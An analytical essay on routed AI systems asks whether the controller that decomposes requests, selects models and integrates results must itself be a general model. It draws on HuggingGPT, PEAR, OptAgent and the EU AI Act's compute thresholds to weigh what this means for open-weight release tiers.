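# Must the Controller of a Routed AI System Be a General Model?

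## Routed AI systems, their controllers and the argument about open release

A routed AI system splits the work of answering a request among several models. One component, the controller, breaks the request into subtasks, picks a model for each and combines the results into a single reply. The models and software tools that the controller can call form the system's pool. Engineers build systems this way because models differ in what they do well and in what they cost. In February 2026, Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched a routed system called Computer. Goldman (2026) reported in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* that Computer drew on 19 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to direct the work and write code, Google's Veo 3.1 to make video, and xAI's Grok to handle light tasks where speed mattered.

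A general model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, is competent at a wide range of unrelated tasks, while a narrow model, such as Veo, is competent at a small family of tasks. The technical question of whether the controller must be general affects policy because some proposals for regulating AI would let anyone download narrow models but keep general ones on their developers' servers. If only a general model can direct the others, people could not build a general assistant from downloaded narrow models alone.

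### One request through HuggingGPT

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) is an early and clear example of a routed system. It connected a language model from OpenAI to the expert models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Language models of the time took in and produced only text, so they could not process images or produce sound, and on some tasks they did worse than small models built for the purpose. Shen and colleagues reasoned that a language model could still manage the expert models because each came with a written description.

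In one demonstration, a user asks HuggingGPT to read an image file showing a line of print from an invoice. The system handles the request in four stages.

**Task planning.** The language model receives the request in a prompt that also contains a list of permitted task types (the system supported 24, including translation and object detection), some worked examples and a form to fill in. The form has four slots for each subtask: its type, an ID number, the numbers of any subtasks that must finish first, and its inputs. For the invoice, the model wrote two entries. Subtask 0 turns the image into text and depends on no other subtask. Subtask 1 turns text into speech, depends on subtask 0, and takes as input a placeholder for the text subtask 0 will produce. The user had not mentioned sound, so the plan rests on a guess that "read" meant "read aloud".

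Hugging Face hosted too many models to describe in one prompt, so ordinary code first discarded those of the wrong type, ranked the rest by number of downloads and kept the top few. The prompt then listed the descriptions of those models as options, and the language model answered with one model's name and a reason. It chose a Microsoft model for printed text and a Facebook model for speech.

**Task execution.** A program carries out this step without the language model. In the invoice example, it ran the text reader to get the invoice number, replaced the placeholder with that number, and ran the speech model on it. The program runs subtasks at the same time when they don't depend on each other.

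**Response generation.** The language model receives the request, the plan, the names of the chosen experts and their outputs, and writes the reply. For the invoice, it did little more than report the number and point to the audio file. It had more to do when a user asked what animal a photograph showed and what the animal was doing, because the three experts the system ran disagreed. An image classifier gave "tiger" a score of 0.89, while a captioning model described a striped zebra lying on a rock. A question-answering model gave "sitting" 0.83 and "laying down" 0.74. The reply identified the animal as a tiger and gave 77.8% confidence that it was lying down, a figure that none of the experts had produced. Choosing the tiger was a sensible way to resolve the experts' disagreement, but the confidence figure was less sensible.

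In HuggingGPT, expert models handled vision and speech, and ordinary code did the filtering and fetching. The language model had three jobs: decomposition, which turns a request into subtasks with an order and dependencies; selection, which matches each subtask to a model; and integration, which checks, reconciles and combines the results. GPT-4 planned better than GPT-3.5 in this role. HuggingGPT and both of those models are now outdated, but later controllers still have the same three jobs.

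### Routers and full controllers

Much of the research called routing concerns only model selection. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes a router as a component that makes a single decision, mapping a query to one model in the pool. It also describes cascades, which try a cheap model first and pass the query to a stronger one if the answer looks poor. Neither method splits the query. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contrasts routers with planners, which split a task, hand the pieces to workers and combine the outputs.

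The company Sakana AI offers one product of each sort. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the faster product, Fugu, selects a single worker for each input. A small layer added to a language model converts the model's internal state into one score per worker, so Fugu can choose without writing any text. The slower product, Fugu-Ultra, composes workflows that use several models.

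The terminology is unsettled. Engineers also call a controller an orchestrator, a coordinator or a conductor, and Cui and colleagues call their system's central model a "router", although it plans as well as selects. The distinction matters because planning and selection are not equally hard. A lightweight component's ability to send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model does not show that it can plan, so evidence about routers in the strict sense, which only select models, applies only to selection.

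### The shop owner's contract

Suppose a shop owner photographs a supplier contract in Portuguese, attaches a spreadsheet of past sales, and asks whether to renew. The pool holds five narrow models: an image text reader, a translator, a contract clause finder, a sales forecaster and a text writer. The contract requires the shop to buy 1,200 units a year and sets a penalty of 4 euros for each unit below that. The forecaster predicts sales of 75 units a month. A workable plan has five steps.

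| Step | Model | Must wait for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the photograph | Text reader | nothing | The contract in Portuguese |
| 2. Translate it | Translator | step 1 | The contract in English |
| 3. Find the terms that matter for renewal | Clause finder | step 2 | 1,200 units a year; 4 euros per missing unit |
| 4. Forecast sales | Sales forecaster | nothing | 75 units a month |
| 5. Write the reply | Text writer | steps 3 and 4 | Advice to the owner |

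The owner asked for none of these steps. Somebody or something had to work out that the answer to a question about renewal depends on a minimum purchase, and that the minimum matters only when compared with a forecast. Selection is easy here because the pool has one obvious candidate for each step. It would be harder with forty translators of uneven quality.

The plan also lacks a step between the fourth and the fifth. The contract counts by the year and the forecaster by the month, so someone has to multiply 75 by 12 to compare the two figures. That gives 900 units, which leaves the shop 300 short and liable for 1,200 euros a year, assuming it orders only what it expects to sell. No model in the pool is assigned this calculation. The clause finder doesn't receive the forecast, the forecaster doesn't receive the contract, and the text writer only puts the conclusion it is given into good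 English. The answer also depends on the shop's profit per unit, which may or may not be in the spreadsheet, and a good reply would point this out. If the shop earns 10 euros on each unit, it makes 9,000 euros and can accept the 1,200-euro penalty. If it earns 1 euro, the owner should let the contract lapse or ask for a lower minimum.

A router could not help with this request, because it would have to send the whole request to one of the five models, and none of them can answer it.

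### Open weights and a narrow-only tier

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as open-weight if the public can download its weights. This is less than open source, because developers who publish weights usually withhold the training code and data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately, retrain it for another purpose and remove its safeguards. A developer can release a model's weights at any time, but cannot recall them afterwards or see how they are used. A narrow-only release tier is a rule that allows open weights for narrow models but not for general ones. It simplifies schemes that sort models by several properties, such as the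 one proposed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). Under a narrow-only tier, the shop owner could download all five models in the pool, but it is an open question what would direct them.

### The argument in five premises

The case that such a tier cannot produce a general assistant runs as follows.

1. Narrow open models can serve as a general assistant only if something combines them.
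2. Combining them takes decomposition, selection and integration.
3. For open-ended requests, at least one of these three jobs needs broad knowledge and reasoning.
4. Only a general model supplies broad knowledge and reasoning.
5. Such a model falls outside the narrow tier.

Therefore a narrow-only tier either yields no general assistant or must admit a general model.

The conclusion concerns assistants built entirely from open models. HuggingGPT's experts were open, but its controller was a closed model that OpenAI served over the internet. A narrow-only tier would still allow that arrangement, and the company serving the controller could still monitor its use and cut off a customer. The argument is about whether people could build such an assistant from downloaded models alone. Those who fear misuse might be glad if they could not, while those who want independence from a few large companies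 would see it as a loss. If the argument fails, the tier has a gap, because people could assemble a general assistant from models that had each passed inspection as narrow.

Premise 1 is open to dispute if "something" means a distinct component. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that general ability may first appear in a group of AI agents none of which has it alone. Their example includes a controller, which sends other agents to collect company filings, extract the figures and analyse the trend, then writes a financial report. But they think such a group could also form without a central controller, if agents can find one another and borrow or buy the skills they lack. An earlier version of the idea is Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a model published by the Future of Humanity Institute in 2019. In it, general intelligence belongs to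 a large collection of services, including services that develop new ones. A person can also do the combining. The shop owner, for example, could run the five models by hand with some idea of which to run first. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* recommends composite systems under human oversight, in which no component comes close to human-level general intelligence and only the whole is both general and highly capable.

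Premise 2 is hardly controversial as a description of the work, but many requests do not require all three jobs. Shen and colleagues collected 3,497 requests to test HuggingGPT's planning. GPT-4 labelled 1,450 of them as single tasks, 1,917 as chains of tasks, and 130 as branching plans like the shop owner's. The single-task requests, about two in five, need no decomposition. Annotators wrote the requests for a test, so these proportions are weak evidence of what people would ask a working assistant to do.

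Premise 3 depends on the word "open-ended". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends leaving the plan to a model when designers cannot list the subtasks beforehand. Its example is reorganising software, where one must learn which parts depend on which before deciding what to change. When designers can list the subtasks, they can write the plan into ordinary code. A firm that sold contract checks to shops could program the five steps in the table and the multiplication by 12, but that program would not help a shop owner who came back with a tax form or a customer's complaint. The dispute is over how much knowledge each of the three jobs takes when requests vary like this, and how many of those requests a large enough stock of ready-made plans could handle.

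Premise 4 is the most contested. Cui and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to direct much stronger commercial models. Sakana AI also describes its controllers as directing models more powerful than themselves. Those who doubt the premise will take this as evidence that a controller can be a modest specialist in delegation. Its defenders can answer that even a small language model is general, because it learned from text on every subject before it learned to delegate.

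That reply casts doubt on premise 5, which is true by definition only if "general" means the same as in premise 4. Not every published scheme restricts systems on the basis of breadth. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) rates OpenAI's early model GPT-3 as very general but not very competent, and places it in the second-lowest of five risk tiers. Toh and Jain would allow open weights for small models of limited capability that serve education, without requiring them to be narrow. Under rules like these, a controller could be general enough to satisfy premise 4 and still weak enough to qualify for open release, whereas a rule based on breadth alone would keep it closed.

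## What it means for a controller to be general

The five-premise argument holds only if "general" means the same thing in premises 4 and 5, but people use the word for at least five properties, and a model can have some of them without the others. So two people can agree on every fact about a controller and still disagree about whether it is general.

### Five properties

*Size* is the number of parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It is the easiest property to state, though some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word).

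*Stored knowledge* is the range of subjects on which the model's weights hold usable information. Researchers can test for it by questioning the model, by training a small program to read the information from its internal states, or by lightly retraining the model to see what knowledge returns. These methods can give different results, because a model that has stopped answering questions about chemistry may still retain much of its knowledge of the subject.

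*Solo breadth* is the range of tasks that a model completes to a stated standard without help from other models. A small chat model will attempt a sonnet, a tax question and a sorting program, so whether it counts as broad depends heavily on how good the results must be.

*Delegation breadth* is the range of requests that a controller can manage by giving the work to others. Because the result also depends on the pool, the definition has to separate a bad controller from a bad pool. Let S(c, M) be the set of requests that controller c completes acceptably with pool M, and let B(M) be the set that the best possible controller could complete with the same pool. Then c has wide delegation breadth for M if S(c, M) covers most of B(M) across many unrelated kinds of request. If nothing in the pool can read Portuguese, the shop owner's contract may lie outside B(M), in which case failing on it does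 not count against the controller. Researchers cannot measure B(M) directly, because nobody has the best possible controller, but they can find part of it by trying many ways of dividing and assigning each request and noting whether any works.

*System capability*, S(c, M), is what the controller and the pool achieve together, not a property of the controller alone. Suppose the pool contains one strong general model, and the controller is a single line of code that forwards every request to it. The system is as general as that model, although the controller has no parameters and no knowledge. The controller even does fairly well on delegation breadth, because sending everything to the strongest model is a decent policy for that pool. Delegation breadth is therefore informative for the argument about open release only when every model in the pool is narrow.

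Much of the disagreement over small controllers comes from people switching between these properties. Someone who points to a controller with 7 billion parameters directing much stronger models is talking about size. Someone who replies that even a small language model is general is talking about stored knowledge. A regulator who worries about people assembling a general assistant from open parts is talking about system capability.

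### Small models with broad training

A small model can be general. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes eight open-weight language models with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters. The team trained all eight on the same 36 trillion tokens, covering 119 languages and dialects, in the same three stages. The first stage used more than 30 trillion tokens of general material, the second used about 5 trillion with a larger share of science, programming and reasoning, and the third used hundreds of billions from long documents.

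The smallest model lacks depth. It processed 60,000 tokens per parameter, so it can have kept only a little of their content. It would probably lose rare facts and long chains of reasoning before it lost whole subjects. It might give the wrong date for a treaty but still identify a question as one about diplomatic history, which may be enough for some of a controller's work.

Size is also an unreliable guide to competence. According to the same report, the Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters performed about as well as the 14-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, Qwen2.5, and the 4-billion Qwen3 model about as well as the 7-billion Qwen2.5 model. (A base model is the pretrained model from which developers make chat models and specialists.) A rule that closed every model above 10 billion parameters would have applied to the 14-billion model but not to the 8-billion model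 that roughly matched it.

A large model can also be narrow. For example, a developer could train a model with many billions of parameters only on weather records, and it would forecast weather.

### Bounded tasks and bounded knowledge

A controller can have a narrow job and broad knowledge. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) distinguishes two ways to limit what an AI system can do. Builders can restrict the information the system has, or they can train it for one task without restricting its information.

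Drexler's example was machine translation. The task is tightly bounded, since a translator takes in one string of text and returns another. But to match a skilled human across all kinds of text, the system would have to understand people's motives, cultural references, sport, technical subjects and much else. A system that knows nothing about football will badly translate a sentence about a striker burying the ball in the top corner. Drexler expected developers to keep adding knowledge of the world to such systems because it would improve their translations, while the task stayed the same.

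Drexler supported this with Google's translation research of 2016. One model handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than a single-pair model used, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. In the multilingual models, sentences with the same meaning had internal representations that lay close together even when the sentences were in different languages, and well apart from those of sentences with other meanings. Drexler took this as a sign that the models represented meaning largely independently of any one language. The finding shows that training on a narrow task can produce something broader than a bilingual dictionary. It is much weaker evidence of knowledge about football or human motives, and Drexler described what such systems learned as knowledge "of limited kinds yet indefinite scope".

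He also pointed out that nobody had to write a formal specification of translation, because the training examples and the measure of error defined the task implicitly. The same can be true of a controller. Its developers supply requests, a pool and a reward for good results, and training produces a component that delegates.

Delegation looks like a bounded task in Drexler's sense, since the controller takes in a request and outputs a plan or the name of a model. Such a controller might never answer a question itself, which would leave it with almost no solo breadth. But to plan how to handle the shop owner's request, it needs to know that supply contracts often set minimum purchases and that a minimum affects whether to renew. The next request may be about a rash or a leaking roof, so the knowledge it needs has no obvious limit. Premise 3 could therefore be true even of a controller that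 can only delegate.

The comparison with translation has a weak point, though. A translation is supposed to have the same content as the original and doesn't set off further actions, whereas a controller's output directs other models and can have any effect that the models in the pool can produce. Drexler thought broad understanding was harmless in itself when applied to translation or driving, but potentially very dangerous in autonomous corporations that maximise profit without constraint. He left open how many tasks resemble translation. Delegation resembles it in the form of its output, but much less in its consequences.

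Training practice has also changed since 2019. The translators that Drexler discussed learned translation from the start. Developers now commonly train a base model on text on many subjects, then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) for the task they want. A model fine-tuned for a single task may keep much of the base model's wider ability, which someone with the weights could recover.

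### Five hard cases

The table compares five possible controllers on the five properties. The last column tests system capability on a single example, the shop owner's contract request, with the five narrow models as the pool. The entries are judgements based on how each controller works, not measurements.

| Controller | Size | Stored knowledge | Solo breadth | Delegation breadth | Likely result on the contract |
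|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat model fine-tuned to delegate | 8 billion | Broad | Broad, to a modest standard | Possibly broad, depending on training | A plausible plan, including the multiplication by 12 |
| Classifier that reads a language model's internal states and discards its text | 0.6 billion, plus a thin scoring layer | Broad but shallow | One task, scoring models | Selection only | Failure, if it picks one model per request |
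| Maths specialist fine-tuned from a general base | That of its base | Broad, deepest in maths | Wider than its label | Unknown without training in delegation | Correct arithmetic, uncertain plan |
| Hand-written rule table | No parameters | Only what its authors wrote into it | None | Requests its authors foresaw | Success if they foresaw contracts |
| Human dispatcher | Not applicable | Broad | Broad, with gaps | Broad but slow | Success |

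Some controllers have only 8 billion parameters. Nvidia's Orchestrator-8B, for instance, is a general chat model, Qwen3-8B, with some extra training. Fine-tuning can weaken skills that the new examples don't exercise, so only testing can show how much of the original ability remains. A simple test is to remove the pool and give the controller a varied set of tasks. If it still does most of them passably, it has solo breadth, regardless of its size or what its developers call it.

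It is harder to say whether the classifier is general. Like Sakana AI's Fugu, it scores the models in the pool from a language model's internal state, the numbers the language model computes from a request. The same company's Trinity does roughly this with Qwen3-0.6B. A single choice among seven models carries less than three bits of information, which is a very narrow output. But the classifier can favour a chemistry model for chemistry questions only if the numbers differ between chemistry and cookery, and the language model learned that difference in its general training. If the designers left the language model's own weights unchanged, anyone who had them could also remove the scoring layer and get a text generator back. Whether the classifier has solo breadth depends on whether "the model" means the part that outputs the choice or the whole downloaded file.

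Maths specialists raise the same difficulty for the pool. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Math by training the general Qwen2.5 base further on mathematics. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* calls it a domain-specific model, and the team used it to produce mathematical text for training Qwen3, as part of an effort whose output included textbooks and exercises. A model that can help with such material can do more than calculate. The shop owner's translator, clause finder and text writer would probably also be language models fine-tuned from general bases. If a general base makes a controller general, it makes these three general too, and a narrow-only tier would exclude most of the pool. A tier that accepts them despite their general bases cannot fairly exclude a controller fine-tuned in the same way because of its base.

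The rule table is the clearest example of a controller that is not general. It might contain an instruction to run the text reader on any photograph and the translator on any text that is not in English. All of its knowledge came from the people who wrote it, so it cannot handle cases they did not foresee.

The human dispatcher shows that solo breadth and delegation breadth can differ. An ambulance dispatcher must recognise a heart attack from a caller's description but doesn't need to be able to treat one. Likewise, a person who reads no Portuguese can see that the contract needs translating and can direct the rest of the work. Delegating a task can therefore take less skill than doing it, but it still takes some knowledge of the subject. A dispatcher who handled every kind of request would need to know a little about a great many subjects.

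### The European Union's definition

Anyone who writes a rule for general models has to choose among these properties. The EU's AI Act is one example, although it does not create a narrow-only tier. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, among other duties, and exempts many open-source developers from some of these duties.

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the definition in full. Such a model displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the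 market.

Solo breadth is the closest of the five properties to this definition. The definition doesn't mention size, and it concerns what a model can do rather than what information it holds. It fits the 8-billion-parameter controller reasonably well. Whether it fits the classifier depends largely on whether selecting a model for a task counts as performing the task, which the definition leaves unclear.

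It also gives no way to measure a "wide range". The Act's preamble suggests a shortcut based on size. Models with at least a billion parameters should count as general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data with self-supervision, meaning that the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts. The Commission judged a precise list of capabilities and tasks to be infeasible and wanted conditions that developers could easily check. Its guidelines therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model is presumptively general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

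- its training took more than 10²³ FLOP
- it can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video

The second condition gives particular weight to language because, in the Commission's view, models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

An earlier draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission said it raised the threshold tenfold because several of the smaller models behind the draft figure came from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers, and so were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

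The guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, and a model above it is not if it can do only a few. For example, the Commission does not count a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP purely to transcribe speech as general-purpose, even though it generates text and its training compute is ten times the threshold.

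These rules remain current. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Article 3(63) unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published three days later, still gives the threshold as 10²³ FLOP. However, the guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

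### The compute calculation

The European Commission allows an approximation of training compute for some large language models that are built on the transformer, the standard design, and are dense, meaning that they use every parameter on every token. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B are both dense models. The formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

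Qwen3-8B has 8.2 billion parameters, slightly more than its name suggests. With 36 trillion tokens, its training compute comes to

6 × (8.2 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For Qwen3-0.6B the figure is

6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The table lists these alongside two models from the Commission's guidelines. Model A is a real language model that the Commission does not name, and the speech transcriber is hypothetical.

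| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 18 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.3 |
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 0.75 |
| Speech transcriber | not given | not given | 10²⁴ | 10 |

Both Qwen3 models exceed the threshold, so the EU would presume that each is general-purpose. This gives some support to the view that small controllers are general models underneath. The smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, only just qualifies. The Commission allows developers' estimates to be off by 30 per cent, and an error of that size could put the model above or below the threshold.

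Model A shows that compute is only loosely related to generality. It has six times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B but falls below the compute threshold because its developers trained it on less than a tenth as much text. The preamble's test of a billion parameters would instead count Model A as general and exclude Qwen3-0.6B, but neither test measures which model can do more tasks.

Compute also doesn't measure what the training data was about, which is why the speech transcriber needs an exception. Nor does it measure what a small model gains from larger ones. The Qwen team trained its smaller models partly by distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's outputs, and the guidelines do not count the compute used to train the stronger model.

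Later specialisation also barely changes the compute total. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B into a controller on 100 million tokens would add about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one part in 360,000, whether the training made the model broader or narrower. Under the Commission's separate test for modifications, a developer who modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Qwen3-8B, that would mean about 12 trillion tokens of further training. This threshold sensibly spares small developers paperwork, but it cannot show whether a general assistant has become a specialist. By compute alone, the fine-tuned controller, the classifier and the maths specialist would all be classed with their base models, whatever they now do.

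A controller's training compute also doesn't depend on the pool of models it can call. The one-line program that forwards every request to a strong general model took no training, yet it directs a general system. A test of whether a controller can run a general assistant built from narrow parts has to give it unfamiliar requests and only narrow models to call, then compare its results with the best anyone can get from the same pool.

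## Breaking a request into subtasks

The best argument for a general controller is that breaking a request into subtasks well often means adding steps the user didn't mention. The shop owner, for example, needed the minimum purchase compared with the sales forecast but didn't ask for it. The controller may have to plan that comparison before any model has read the contract, so it must rely on prior knowledge of such contracts.

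The same thing happens in specialised systems. *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) describes a routed system for managing energy in buildings, with one controller, 11 specialist agents and 72 software tools. In the demonstration, a building manager asks how energy use, cost and comfort would change with more efficient cooling equipment and a larger battery, and what cooling the rooms early would add. The manager doesn't ask for a simulation of the unaltered building, but the changes can't be measured without one. The controller, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, planned three simulations, starting with the unaltered building.

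The designers of a building system can program unstated steps in advance, but requests to a general assistant are too varied for that. Someone who wants the cheapest flight to Delhi next week may also need to know whether a visa will arrive in time, and someone who asks how long to roast a frozen joint may need to thaw it first. These steps come from different subjects, and a controller that knows nothing about a subject will tend to leave out the steps that depend on it.

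A generic rule would not remove the need for broad knowledge. A controller could always extract every obligation from a document and compare it with all the other data the user supplied, which would catch the minimum purchase without any understanding of supply contracts. But a contract with 30 clauses and a spreadsheet with 12 columns give 360 possible comparisons, nearly all of them pointless, such as the delivery address against last year's sales. The system would still have to pick out the few that matter. A separate model could do this, but it would need the broad knowledge that the controller lacked.

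### Why good workers cannot rescue a bad plan

Let p be the probability that a plan contains every subtask the request needs. Let q be the probability of success when it does, and r the probability of success when it doesn't. Then

P(success) = pq + (1 − p)r

If the workers do only what the plan assigns them, a missing subtask stays missing, so r, the chance of success with a bad plan, is zero. The overall chance of success is then pq, where p is the chance that the plan is good and q is the chance that the workers succeed with a good plan. This cannot exceed p. A controller that plans correctly half the time and never revises its plans will succeed on at most 50% of requests, even with perfect workers. If the workers succeed on 90% of good plans, the success rate is 45%. Making those workers perfect would add 5 percentage points, whereas raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 9.

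In practice r can be above zero. If the shop's text writer were a strong general model, it might do the missing multiplication by 12 without being asked, though a narrow model probably wouldn't. The limit is therefore tightest when every model in the pool is narrow, which is the case that matters for open release.

Jiang and colleagues examined 2,650 runs in which the controller told specialist agents which tools to use. The specialists followed the plan in 82.7% of runs, with a mean accuracy of 52.5%. When they deviated, accuracy dropped by 26.2%. Most deviations left out a tool, and these did the most harm. Adding a tool, the closest thing to repairing a plan with a missing step, accounted for only 3.5% of deviations (about 16 runs) and had no significant effect on accuracy. The specialists were better at correcting details, since changing a tool's settings raised accuracy by 9.9%.

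The deviations may not have caused the failures, because specialists may deviate more often when the plan is bad. A mean of 52.5% is also weak evidence that the plans they followed were good. But the results are consistent with the view that workers seldom add a step the controller left out.

### Revising the plan

The 50% limit applies only if the controller never revises its plan. Suppose that p is 0.5, the workers are perfect, and the controller notices a bad plan with probability d and writes a new one. If each new plan has the same chance of being right, and the controller never rejects a good plan, then with unlimited attempts

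P(success) = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

| Chance of noticing a bad plan (d) | Success with one revision | Success with unlimited revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% |

The assumption that each new plan has a fresh chance of being right is weak, because a controller that has never encountered minimum purchases will leave out the comparison again unless something has changed between attempts. Feedback can provide that change. Once the translator has returned the contract in English, the controller has the clause about 1,200 units in its input. It then only has to recognise that the clause matters, which takes less knowledge than predicting that such a clause might exist.

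The value of d also depends on the kind of mistake. A tool that receives a date in the wrong format returns an error message, but if the plan omits the comparison with the forecast, the system still produces a fluent letter of advice with no sign that a step is missing.

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on feedback. It tested pairs of language models on 84 tasks in banking, office messaging, travel and calendar management. One task is to book a particular Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. A planner inspects the relevant records and writes a list of steps, and an executor carries them out with software tools. The planner can then look at the records again and write a new plan. At the end, a program checks whether the answer and the altered records meet the requirements.

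In one experiment, the researchers varied whether each model received a history of the task so far. Giving the planner this memory raised the success rate by 11 to 34 percentage points in all nine planner-executor pairs. With GPT-5-mini as planner and the smaller GPT-5-nano as executor, success rose from 65.6% to 81.0%. Giving the executor a memory as well made little difference to the pairs from OpenAI and DeepSeek. A planner without memory still had access to the current state of the records, so much of the benefit seems to come from information about what the system has already tried.

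The memory experiment also allowed more rounds of planning and execution than the main one. With the same memory settings, the OpenAI pairs scored 10 to 16 points higher with the extra rounds and the DeepSeek pairs 5 to 7 points higher, while the three Google pairs scored slightly or considerably lower. Replanning can therefore loosen the limit usefully, but it can also spoil work that was going well.

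### Stronger and weaker planners

The main experiment in *PEAR* varied the planner and the executor separately. Dong and colleagues used three pairs of models, each with a stronger and a weaker model, and tested all four combinations of planner and executor within each pair. The table gives the percentage of tasks each combination completed.

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger in both roles | Weaker executor | Weaker planner | Weaker in both roles |
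|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 70.2 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash | 64.4 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 79.0 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 76.2 |

Dong and colleagues concluded that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor. Their results with OpenAI models strongly support this. Replacing the executor with the weaker model did not lower the score, while replacing the planner lowered it by more than 21 points. With the Google models, a weak executor was nearly as harmful as a weak planner. Swapping the DeepSeek models made so little difference in any role that those results don't test the conclusion.

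The experiment's design favoured this result, because the executor was instructed to carry out the steps exactly in order, without skipping any, and to take its facts from the tools. This pushes r in the earlier formula towards zero. For tasks of this kind, once a planner is good enough, further strength apparently adds little. With GPT-5-nano as executor, the full GPT-5 completed 72.3% of the tasks as planner, against 71.8% for GPT-5-mini.

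An older comparison found larger gaps. In 2023, Shen and colleagues tried several language models as HuggingGPT's controller and compared their plans with ones human experts had written for 46 complex requests. On requests that needed a chain of subtasks, GPT-4 planned 41% correctly, GPT-3.5 18%, and the open models Vicuna-7B and Alpaca-7B 7% and 0%. On requests that needed a branching plan, the figures were 58%, 21%, 10% and 4%, in the same order. The scoring covered only the types of subtask, not their inputs, so a plan scored as correct could still fail.

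The open models also had weaknesses beyond planning. In a separate test with 130 requests, human judges approved 79% of the plans by a larger Vicuna model, but the whole system resolved only 16% of the requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, the figures were 91% and 63%. Most of Vicuna's failures must therefore have come after the planning stage, when the language model also had to choose the experts and write the replies.

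Shen and colleagues also found that worked examples could make up for some of the difference between models. When the examples in the prompt covered ten task types instead of two, GPT-3.5's score on branching plans rose from 43 to 64, equalling GPT-4's score with examples of six types. A planner can therefore get some of the knowledge it needs from a library of plans, at least when new requests resemble those in the library.

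In the building-energy experiments, Jiang and colleagues tried five language models as controller and the same five as specialists, in all 25 pairings, on 53 test requests. The choice of controller affected accuracy much more than the choice of specialists. GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model, was 91% to 95% accurate on both simple and complex requests. The four open models ranged from 1.7 billion to 30 billion parameters, and the larger ones did not consistently do better. The 4-billion model failed completely on 49.3% of runs, compared with 45.2% for the 1.7-billion model. The 30-billion model sometimes did worse than a 9-billion one, partly because it timed out or crashed more often on the researchers' hardware.

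Accuracy here means agreement with an expected list of agents, tools, steps and settings, so a sound plan that differed from the list would score lower. Accuracy also depended on how the researchers presented the task. When the controller received the full descriptions of all the tools and planned in one go, its plans matched the expected steps only 22% of the time. When it first chose the relevant agents and tools by name, and then read only those tools' descriptions, its plans matched 67% of the time. Since the models knew the same amount about buildings in both arrangements, much of what looks like a planner's ignorance may be difficulty handling a long prompt.

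Every planner and executor in these comparisons was a general language model. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model belongs to the broadly trained Qwen3 family. The studies compare stronger general models with weaker ones, so they don't show how a narrow model would perform. Weak planners may fail because they know too little about the world, or because they lose track of dependencies and fill in forms badly. The results would support the claim that a controller needs broad knowledge only if the first explanation is correct. A clearer test would use a planner that is good at ordering steps but knows only one subject, such as a formal planner with a hand-written domain model.

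### What a planner can look up

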